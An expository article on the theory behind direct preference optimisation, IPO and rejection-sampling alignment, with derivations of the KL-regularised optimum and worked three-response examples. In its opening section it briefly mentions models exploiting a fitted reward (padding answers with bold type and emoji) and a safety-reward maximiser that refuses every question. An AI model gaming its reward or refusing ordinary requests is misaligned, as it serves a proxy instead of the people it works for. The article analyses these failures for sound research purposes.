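# How far theory supports direct preference optimisation and rejection-sampling alignment

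## The objective: reward with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Preference tuning is a late stage of language-model training in which developers shift the model towards responses that people or automatic checks judge better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text (the prompt), and a response is sampled from those probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes the model on pairs of responses, one of which was judged better than the other. Rejection-sampling methods tune it on responses that scored well. Most earlier preference tuning used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error. DPO and rejection-sampling methods do not run it, but the mathematical case for both rests on a reinforcement-learning problem, which is to maximise a reward while staying near a fixed reference model.

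### Comparisons, rewards and RLHF

DPO was meant to replace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe RLHF in three phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model on examples of good answers. In the second, they draw two responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, have labellers pick the better one, and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. In the third, policy optimisation, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of high-scoring responses. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to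 actions, and in RLHF the policy is the language model.

Labellers compare because, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, point out, comparing two answers is easier than giving either one an absolute score. To get from comparisons to a numerical reward r, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

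A response has a 50% chance of being preferred if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. The developer fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the collected pairs.

Only reward differences enter this formula, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward. The model also rules out cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, accept this restriction for simplicity, while Wu and colleagues also analyse a general preference model without an underlying reward. Many proofs assume rewards between 0 and 1, which under Bradley–Terry caps every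 win rate at 73%. If labellers agree 99% of the time about some pair, the reward gap must be ln 99, or about 4.6.

Feedback can come as comparisons or as absolute ratings, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a right-or-wrong mark on a mathematics problem. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) treat both. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes that the objective stays the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a correctness check.

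### A whole response as one action

In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a context, picks one action and receives a reward, which ends the round. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, treat RLHF as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as context and the complete response as action. A model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but Song and colleagues consider the simplification fair because the text so far and the chosen token fully determine the next situation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, conclude from the same observation that the single-action and token-by-token problems are statistically equivalent. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so choosing the token probabilities also sets the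 distribution over whole responses.

The equivalence applies to data, not computing time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, too many for any algorithm to list. The equivalence also fails when something outside the model adds randomness to the text, such as a search tool or a person replying in the middle of the task, because the model then controls only part of what follows.

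### The objective and its optimum

Maximising reward alone gives poor models. The maximiser is typically deterministic and always returns its top-scoring response. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a safety reward, whose maximiser tends to refuse every question. The fitted reward is also wrong in places, and a model under strong pressure finds those places: Zhao and colleagues mention policies that fill their answers with bold type and emoji. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. For a policy π the objective is

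J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with prompts x from a fixed distribution and responses y from π. The weight β sets the price of departure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. This is the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages log(π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)) over responses drawn from the reference model. Both are zero when the two models agree, and positive otherwise. As Song and colleagues stress, estimating the reverse KL takes fresh responses from the model in training, whereas responses from the reference model suffice for the forward KL.

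The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes a few lines. Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. Both terms are averages over π, so they combine:

J(π) = E_π[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Now define the normalising constant Z as the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This is the tilted policy, or Gibbs policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this expression for r into the objective, and the π_ref terms cancel:

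J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and vanishes only when π equals π*. So the tilted policy is the unique optimum, its value is β log Z, and every other policy falls short by exactly

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*).

With several prompts, the same argument applies to each, and the overall shortfall is the average across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum this way, and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) states the shortfall identity for complete responses. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies exp(r/β) and Z by the same factor, which leaves π* unchanged. Finding π* therefore does not require knowing this constant, which comparisons cannot determine.

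By this identity, maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the distance between the policy and π*. RLHF uses policy optimisation to try to reduce that distance. DPO rewrites the Bradley–Terry likelihood in terms of the policy, and rejection sampling can turn draws from π_ref into approximate draws from π*.

### Three responses

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. The tilted weights are 0.5, 0.3 · e ≈ 0.815 and 0.2 · e² ≈ 1.478. They sum to Z ≈ 2.793, and dividing by Z gives the optimal probabilities, about 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

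| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.327 |
| Tilted policy | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 0 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 0.637 |

The policy that always answers C earns the most reward but still scores below the reference model. Its shortfall of 0.637 equals −ln 0.529, as follows from the identity. Its forward KL is infinite because the reference model sometimes produces A and B, and this policy never does.

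At the optimum, the reward minus β times the log-ratio to the reference is the same for every response, here 1.027. Zhang and Zhang base a training loss on this property, because if this adjusted reward differs between responses to the same prompt, the model has not reached the optimum.

The optimum depends strongly on the weight β. At β = 10 the optimal probabilities are about 0.465, 0.308 and 0.227, close to the reference. At β = 0.1 response C has a probability above 0.999. The weight also has meaning only relative to a fixed reference. Zhang and Zhang show that solving the problem exactly for T rounds, using each solution as the next round's reference, gives the same result as a single round at β/T. Two rounds at β = 1 would raise the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.529 and then to 0.801.

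### Realisability and coverage

The analysis so far assumes that the reward is known and the policy can be any distribution. Real training uses a finite set of comparisons and a network of fixed size, and proofs about it add two kinds of assumption.

Realisability means that the class of functions or models contains the one the method is meant to find. Zhao and colleagues assume that the class of reward functions contains the true reward. Foster and colleagues instead assume that the class of policies contains the tilted policy. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the same policy assumption, with the class typically being all settings of the weights in one architecture. The policy assumption is the natural one for DPO, which has no separate reward model.

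Let μ be the distribution that the compared responses came from, which may be the reference model, another model or a mixture of several. The coverage coefficient of a policy π is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y. If a fitted reward has average absolute error e on responses from μ, its average absolute error on responses from π is at most the coverage coefficient times e. A coefficient of 3 does little harm, but a coefficient of a million allows a small error on the data to become a very large error on the responses that the tuned model will write.

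Three conditions differ in which policies must have a bounded coefficient:

- Global coverage requires a bound that holds for every policy. Since one policy always gives the rarest response, the bound is at least the reciprocal of that response's probability under μ.
- KL-ball coverage requires a bound only for policies within a given reverse KL of the reference model.
- Single-policy coverage requires it for the comparison policy alone, meaning the policy that the proof measures the trained model against, often π*.

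In the three-response example, with μ equal to the reference model, the global coefficient is 1/0.2 = 5. The coefficient for π* alone is 0.529/0.2 ≈ 2.65. For all policies at least as close to the reference as π* (a reverse KL of at most 0.323), the coefficient is about 2.83.

The gaps are far wider for real text. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has probability 2^(−100), so the global coefficient is at least about 10^30. The KL-ball condition is weaker, but Song and colleagues warn that its coefficient can also be huge. A policy can place a small probability δ on a response that the reference almost never gives. If the KL is limited to ε, the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's can reach roughly exp(ε/δ), which is e^100 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. Because a small KL alone does not ensure a small coefficient, Song and colleagues assume that the coefficient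 is reasonably small.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) treats single-policy coverage as the gold standard, because a method that needs nothing more can compete with any policy that the data cover well. Methods usually earn this guarantee through pessimism: they lower the reward estimate where data are scarce, so that the policy does not favour responses whose reward is overestimated by chance. The paper measures coverage by the average of the ratio under π instead of its maximum. The average is never larger than the maximum, and for π* in the example it is 1.75.

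The KL penalty supplies some coverage by itself. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. Then exp(r/β) is at most exp(R/β), and Z, an average of numbers no smaller than 1, is at least 1. Hence

π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z ≤ exp(R/β).

Wu and colleagues prove this bound and a matching lower bound on the ratio, exp(−R/β), for R = 1. The optimum therefore has a finite coverage coefficient whenever the data come from the reference model. If the data come from elsewhere, the bound does not establish whether the coefficient is finite.

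The bound is finite but can still be large. For R = 1 and β = 0.1 it is e^10, about 22,000. If R must be 4.6 to allow for 99% agreement between labellers, the bound at the same β is 99^10, or roughly 10^20. These are worst cases, because the ratio for a response also cannot exceed one over its reference probability. If the reference model gives the best response once in a hundred draws, that response's ratio is at most 100 whatever β is. The exponential bound is nearly exact only when good responses are very rare. For example, if R = 1, β = 0.1, and the reference model gives the only response with reward 1 once in a million draws, with all other responses having reward 0, the ratio for that response is about 21,600, but the optimal policy still gives it only 2% of the time.

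The bound weakens outside the one-action setting. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) studies tasks of about H steps with a reward of up to 1 at each. When the outcome of every step is deterministic, the ratio for a whole trajectory is at most exp(H/β), which is the same bound with R = H. That argument fails when outcomes are random, and Liu proves only that an event of probability p under the optimum has a reference probability of at least a constant times p raised to a power above 1. The shortfall identity still holds, with the KL taken between distributions over whole trajectories.

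### What each kind of evidence can show

The derivation above is exact for any bounded reward and any reference model, but it doesn't show that training reaches the optimum. In practice, PPO-style algorithms optimise approximations to the objective. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a single-prompt problem in which the starting model gives a best response with probability at least 1/6. Even with exact gradients, a basic policy-gradient method still needs a number of steps that grows exponentially as the target accuracy tightens, whatever the weight on the KL penalty.

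Error bounds account for finite data. An upper bound guarantees a small shortfall on every problem that meets its assumptions. If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, though the method may still work. A lower bound describes the worst case. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is some problem on which reaching a small shortfall ε requires on the order of log N/(βε) samples, where N measures the size of the reward class. This limits general guarantees, but a given chat model may be much easier to tune.

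A counterexample with only three responses can refute a general claim, but finding out how often the failure occurs in practice requires measurement. Researchers can measure this in controlled training experiments, where they change one factor, such as the source of the responses, and hold the rest fixed. These experiments provide causal evidence for the models, data and hyperparameters tried, but how far the results apply beyond those is a matter of judgement.

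Published recipes for training released models tend to change data, loss and reward together, so a high final score is weak evidence that any one of them helped. Huang and colleagues find little consensus among the recipes for leading open models, even on which objective to optimise. Recipes are better evidence about the theory's assumptions, because they can show where the compared responses came from and which model served as the reference.

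## Derivations: when DPO has the same optimum as RLHF

The formula for the tilted policy gives the optimal policy for a given reward function. DPO inverts this formula, treating any policy as the optimum for some reward, and fits that reward to the comparisons by adjusting the policy. If the fit is exact, the fitted policy is already the RLHF optimum, so no reinforcement learning is needed. The algebra is sound, and disputes about it mostly concern the labels.

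### From the tilted policy to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the reward written in terms of the tilted policy, β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Computing Z(x) is impractical, but two responses to the same prompt share it, so it cancels from the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

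Putting the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each label in terms of the optimal policy and the reference model alone:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

The optimal policy is unknown, so the last step puts a trainable policy π_θ in its place and chooses the weights θ by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model. With y_w for the winner of a pair and y_l for the loser, the DPO loss is the average over the collected pairs of

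−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The implicit reward is r̂_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Computing the loss for a pair requires the log-probabilities of both responses under π_θ and π_ref, and training never samples from the model. The partition function also cancels when labellers rank several responses instead of two.

In the three-response example, β = 1 and the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. The implicit rewards at the optimum are the log-ratios of the tilted policy to the reference, which are log(0.179/0.5) ≈ −1.027 for A, log(0.292/0.3) ≈ −0.027 for B and log(0.529/0.2) ≈ 0.973 for C. Each equals the true reward minus log Z ≈ 1.027, so the implicit rewards differ by 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C, as the true rewards do.

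Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward in terms of a policy excludes no pattern of Bradley–Terry preferences, as long as the reference model gives every response a positive probability and the policy can be any distribution. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and equivalent rewards produce the same preferences. Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that is the implicit reward of some policy, namely the one for which Z(x) = 1.

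### The gradient and where it vanishes

For a single pair, a gradient step on the DPO loss changes the weights in the direction

β · σ(r̂_θ(x, y_l) − r̂_θ(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

The bracket raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The factor σ(…) is a weight, close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Training usually starts from the reference model, where all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. (The paper's appendix prints the weight with winner and loser swapped. The version in its main text is the right one.)

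The weight also determines where training ends. Suppose labellers prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and let u be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. Labels in favour of y₁ occur with frequency p and have weight 1 − σ(u). Labels in favour of y₂ occur with frequency 1 − p, have weight σ(u), and act in the opposite direction. The net push on u is proportional to

p(1 − σ(u)) − (1 − p)σ(u) = p − σ(u),

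which is zero exactly when σ(u) = p. For C against A in the example, p is about 0.881. The net push starts at 0.381 and vanishes at u = 2, the true reward difference. What stops the gap from growing further is the 12% of labels that favour A.

Without the weight, the net push would be p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for every u, so the gap would grow without limit for any p above one half. Rafailov and colleagues found that an unweighted version could make the language model degenerate.

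The loss constrains only changes relative to the reference, so a response that usually wins need not gain probability. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that both responses in a pair can become less likely while their ratio moves in favour of the preferred one. In the example, both A and B become less likely at the exact optimum because probability moves to C. Labellers prefer B to A 73% of the time, but B's probability still falls from 0.3 to 0.292, while A's falls from 0.5 to 0.179.

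### What exact equivalence needs

"Equivalence" covers two claims. The weaker is that DPO returns the same policy as RLHF does with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves this even for preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model. The proof shows that the Bradley–Terry loss of any reward equals the DPO loss of its tilted policy, and that every policy is the tilted policy of some reward, so the two minimisations are the same problem written in different variables. It requires an unrestricted policy and a Bradley–Terry loss with a finite minimiser.

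The stronger claim is that DPO returns the tilted policy for the reward that actually generated the labels. This needs more:

- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Wills and colleagues give an exact test. For any three responses, the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first must sum to zero. If C beats B 73% of the time and B beats A 73% of the time, C must beat A 88% of the time. If C beat A only 73% of the time, the ordering would still be consistent, but no reward function would reproduce all three numbers.
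- The policy class contains the tilted policy. Otherwise the minimiser is a compromise, which can depend on how often each pair appears in the data.
- The comparisons connect every response that the tilted policy can give. Comparing A with B and B with C also settles the ratio between A and C, but if no chain of comparisons joins two responses, their ratio stays open.
- The data are unlimited, so that label frequencies equal the true probabilities. With 100 labels on a pair whose true win rate is 73%, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of about 0.23. Dividing by β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, turns this into an error of 2.3 in the log-ratio of the two responses, almost a factor of ten in their relative probability.
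- Training finds the global minimum. The loss is convex in the implicit rewards, but it isn't convex in the weights of a neural network, so gradient descent has no general guarantee of getting there.

Under the conditions above, the compared responses do not have to come from the reference model, because any data distribution that covers the same responses leads to the same minimiser. Changing the π_ref in the loss does change the minimiser, which is the tilted policy for that π_ref. In the three-response example, a uniform reference with the same labels would give probabilities of about 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 instead of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

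Developers who train on public comparisons often lack the model that generated the responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using it as the reference. This may well reduce the mismatch between the data and the reference, as they intend, but it also changes the target.

### What the comparisons leave open

Xiong and colleagues work out what DPO learns when data are unlimited but the data distribution μ misses some responses. For a fixed prompt, with both responses drawn independently from μ, the loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and those the policy implies. It is smallest when the two agree on every pair that μ can produce. For any two responses that μ covers, this means

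π_θ(y₁|x)/π_θ(y₂|x) = π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x).

π_θ is therefore a constant multiple of π* on the covered responses, but it can be anything on the uncovered ones. The constant depends on how much probability π_θ assigns to the uncovered responses.

Suppose μ produces A and B but never C. The loss then fixes the ratio of B's probability to A's at 0.292/0.179 ≈ 1.63, but not the probability of C. Writing each policy as its probabilities of A, B and C, the policies (0.380, 0.620, almost 0), (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) and (0.004, 0.006, 0.990) all reach the same minimal loss. Only the second is the RLHF optimum, and the first scores below the reference model on the RLHF objective.

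To rule this out, Xiong and colleagues require π* to have a finite coverage coefficient on every prompt. Since the tilted policy gives positive probability to every response the reference model can write, μ must be able to produce all of them too. A dataset with two or four responses per prompt contains very few of these, and a trained network's behaviour on the rest depends on how it generalises from the responses it was trained on. Independent sampling also matters, because it ensures that any two covered responses are eventually compared. A fixed dataset that only compares A with B and C with D covers all four responses, but doesn't determine how likely A and B should be relative to C and D.

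Poor coverage makes the answer ambiguous for RLHF as well as DPO. A reward model fitted only to comparisons of A and B may give C any reward, and each choice leads to a tilted policy that also minimises the DPO loss. The two methods can still resolve the ambiguity differently, because RLHF relies on how a reward network extrapolates and DPO on how a language model does.

### Labels that always agree

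The gradient balances only if some labels go against the majority. If labellers always prefer y₁, then p = 1 and the net push on the gap is 1 − σ(u), which is positive for every u. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows, and no policy attains the minimum. In the limit, the losing response has probability zero for any β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues base their main objection to DPO on this case. With two responses, a uniform reference and labellers who always prefer y₁, a very large β should keep the policy close to uniform, but the DPO loss still leads to a policy that always gives y₁.

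Preference datasets commonly hold a single label for each pair, so the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, even though perfect agreement among people may be rare. The problem is also common with several labels per pair. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent labels all favour it about 51% of the time.

One-sided labels can still produce finite reward gaps. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A once each, the three reward gaps must sum to zero around the cycle. The loss is smallest when all three are zero, so DPO returns the reference model. A finite minimum exists when a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. This condition fails if any response has only won or only lost, and most datasets contain many such responses because each response is compared only a few times.

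Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran small simulations without a language model. In one, they compared each pair of three responses once, and the outcomes formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all probability on the top response for every β they tried. In another, 1,000 responses were equally good and the reference was uniform, so the correct policy was the reference itself. They trained on 1,000 random comparisons, so each response appeared twice on average. After DPO training, many responses that had only lost had a probability of numerically zero. In a version with 100 responses, the policy moved back towards uniform as the number of comparisons rose from 100 to 1,000. In these simulations, the problem therefore comes from having too few labels.

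β still affects the policy before training reaches the limit. Suppose training stops when the implicit reward gap on a pair reaches 5, where the loss is about 0.007. The log-ratio of the two responses has moved by 5/β, which is 0.5 for β = 10 and 50 for β = 0.1. Stopping early can keep the policy near the reference, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge. But the distance depends on both β and when training stops, and the resulting policy need not be the optimum of the stated objective.

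This argument also applies to RLHF. A reward model fitted to the same labels until convergence would have infinite reward gaps, and its tilted policy would give the losing responses probability zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularise the reward model. The underfitted reward stays finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's experiments compare DPO with the authors' own alternative and do not include RLHF.

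An experiment in the original DPO paper uses one-sided labels. Rafailov and colleagues had a fine-tuned GPT-2-large model write four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings. They formed all six pairs per opening and labelled the continuation that a sentiment classifier scored higher as the winner. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached the highest classifier reward at every KL distance from the reference, ahead even of PPO with direct access to the classifier's score. The result shows that DPO can trade reward against KL well under one-sided labels, at least on a simple task, and that two methods derived from the same objective can end up with quite different policies. It cannot confirm that DPO reaches the tilted policy for a given β, because one-sided labels give the DPO loss no finite minimiser when the policy is unrestricted.

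### IPO: a bounded reward

In reply to the problem of certain labels, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues change the objective. They consider a family of objectives in which the policy maximises

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′ | x))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with y from the policy, y′ from the data distribution μ, and Ψ any non-decreasing function. Taking Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds, gives back the RLHF objective when the Bradley–Terry model holds, since the log-odds are then the reward difference and averaging over y′ only subtracts a constant. The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to them, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, so near-certain wins can outweigh any fixed penalty.

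Identity preference optimisation (IPO) takes Ψ(q) = q. The reward of a response becomes its average win rate against responses from μ, which lies between 0 and 1 even if every label is certain. This objective has a tilted policy too, with the win rate in place of the reward, and the authors turn it into a loss on pairs:

(log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β))².

The DPO loss always falls as the difference between the winner's and loser's log-ratios grows, but the IPO loss rises again once that difference passes 1/(2β). With two responses, one of which is always preferred, and a uniform reference, IPO gives the winner probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.512 for β = 10, 0.622 for β = 1 and 0.993 for β = 0.1, so β again controls the distance from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that the population version of the IPO loss has a unique minimum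 when μ and the reference model cover the same responses.

But IPO does not have the same optimum as RLHF. In the three-response example, with μ equal to the reference model, the win rates of A, B and C are about 0.354, 0.569 and 0.760. Tilting the reference by these at β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.427, 0.317 and 0.256, compared with 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 for RLHF. Part of the difference arises because win rates span a narrower range than rewards, so the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The win rates also depend on μ. Even with unlimited labels and complete coverage, a change in where the compared responses come from therefore moves the IPO optimum, whereas the DPO optimum stays the same.

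### Must the optimum rank the preferred response higher?

A more recent objection goes to the derivation itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO tacitly assumes that the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the other. From the tilted policy,

log(π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

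If the reference model strongly favours y_l, the reward term may be too small to reverse the order. The paper's central theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the right-hand side is positive for every pair in the data. The paper reports that 45.5% of pairs violated this condition for one instruction-tuned model, so the claim would matter a good deal if it were true.

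A case with two responses is enough to test it. Let β = 1, let the reference log-ratio of W to L be −3, and let W have a reward 1 higher than L. The reference model gives W about 4.7% of the time. The tilted policy has log-ratio −3 + 1 = −2 and gives W about 11.9% of the time, so it still favours L and violates the condition. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers choose W with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731. For a policy with log-ratio d, the implicit reward gap is d + 3, and the average DPO loss is

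−0.731 · log σ(d + 3) − 0.269 · log σ(−(d + 3)).

Its derivative is σ(d + 3) − 0.731, which is zero only at d = −2. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum although the condition fails, so the "only if" part of the theorem is false for Bradley–Terry labels.

The proof goes wrong because it changes the labels halfway through. To prove sufficiency, Yang and colleagues let the labels follow Bradley–Terry frequencies, so that W sometimes loses, and conclude correctly that the tilted policy minimises the DPO loss. To prove necessity, they use only labels that favour the preferred response. They then raise the log-ratio slightly above that of the tilted policy and observe that the loss falls. But it would also fall if the condition held, because the calculation never uses the violation. The table applies both kinds of label to the test case and to a neutral reference, again with β = 1 and a reward gap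 of 1.

| Reference log-ratio | Condition of Yang and colleagues | Tilted policy | DPO minimiser, Bradley–Terry labels | DPO minimiser, one-sided labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | fails | −2 | −2 | none (log-ratio grows without limit) |
| 0 | holds | 1 | 1 | none (log-ratio grows without limit) |

In both rows, whether DPO matches RLHF depends on the labels, not on the condition on the reference model. Yang and colleagues accept at the start of their proofs that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of the optimal log-ratio. They argue that DPO differs from RLHF because its optimum is at an infinite log-ratio. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had already described this problem, which arises when labels are certain, whether the reference model is good or bad.

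Yang and colleagues are right that a falling DPO loss does not guarantee that the model will give the preferred response the higher probability. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have improved on the reference for a pair but still rank the worse response first. In the test case these are the log-ratios between −3 and 0, which include the RLHF optimum of −2. They note that RLHF also ranks the dispreferred response first here and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and KL. This is correct under the RLHF objective, on which a policy that gave W and L equal probability would score −0.36, compared with 0.08 for the RLHF optimum and 0.05 for the unchanged reference model. Any algorithm that solved this problem exactly, including PPO, would return a model that gives L a higher probability than W.

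The paper also argues that DPO can become stuck in this region because its gradient weakens as the log-ratio approaches zero. With one-sided labels and β = 1, the weight on the test pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.047 at a log-ratio of zero. The gradient never vanishes or changes sign, however, so the policy stays in the region only if training ends too soon. At β = 0.1, the weight would fall only to 0.43, and the slowdown becomes serious only when the reference log-ratio is in the tens, as it can be for long responses. This argument is also in some tension with the theorem. If the optimum under one-sided labels lies at an infinite log-ratio, full training would rank W first, which is the desired outcome.

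The objection therefore combines two problems with different remedies. One-sided labels cause log-ratios to grow without bound, and more labels per pair, early stopping or a bounded loss such as IPO can limit this growth. If the model still favours the worse response after exact optimisation, the cause is the KL-regularised objective. In the test case, a developer could address this second problem by lowering β below 1/3, starting from a better reference model or changing the objective.

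Yang and colleagues' constrained preference optimisation (CPO) changes the objective by adding a term that rewards a higher log-ratio on the training pairs. This term becomes a margin subtracted inside the DPO loss, proportional to 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x). Taken literally, the margin would exceed 10^29 for a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, at the strength they use, so they presumably rescale the probabilities somehow in their experiments.

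One test of CPO used poor reference models, made by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of a preference dataset. Models were then trained from these with DPO or CPO on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by a judge model, DPO reached length-adjusted win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. With the original model as reference and a different judge, the gap was much smaller, with DPO at 25.1% and CPO at 26.6%. These results suggest that a margin helps when the reference model is bad. They are not evidence about whether DPO and RLHF share an optimum, because the comparison includes no model trained by RLHF on the same labels.

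## Derivations: what rejection sampling and best-of-n sample from

DPO reaches the tilted policy by fitting the policy's probability ratios to comparisons. Rejection sampling requires a reward function. It draws responses from the reference model and randomly discards some, more often when the reward is low, so that the rest follow the tilted policy. We assume throughout that the reward is exact, since errors in a learned reward are a separate problem.

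Liu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) that work on language models often uses "rejection sampling" to mean drawing n responses and keeping the best one or the top few. This procedure is best-of-n, and it samples from a different distribution than rejection sampling in the statistical sense.

### A random filter on reference responses

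Rejection sampling draws a response y from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward that any response to the prompt can get. This probability is 1 for a response with reward r_max and smaller for all others. If y is rejected, the procedure draws again.

The probability that a single draw produces y and passes the filter is

π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − r_max)/β).

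Summing this over all responses gives the overall acceptance rate, Z · exp(−r_max/β). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the distribution of accepted responses:

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z = π*(y).

So accepted responses follow the tilted policy exactly. The filter doesn't need Z or the probability of any response. Dai and Du (2026) note in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that samples and reward scores are enough to define this target and sample from it, so the approach also suits models that developers can query but not inspect.

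The expected number of draws per accepted response is one over the acceptance rate, or exp(r_max/β)/Z. This equals the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y), which occurs at the best response. The expected number of draws for exact sampling on a prompt is therefore the coverage coefficient of π* on that prompt, with the reference model as the data distribution. In the three-response example at β = 1, the filter accepts A 13.5% of the time, B 36.8% of the time and C always. Overall it accepts 37.8% of draws, or about one in 2.65, which matches the coefficient for π*.

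Nobody knows r_max for a language model. Overestimating it by c leaves the distribution correct but multiplies the expected number of samples per accepted response by exp(c/β), which is about 150 when c = 0.5 and β = 0.1. If the estimate is too low, every response that scores above it is accepted with certainty, and the accepted responses follow the tilted policy for a reward capped at the estimate instead of the true reward.

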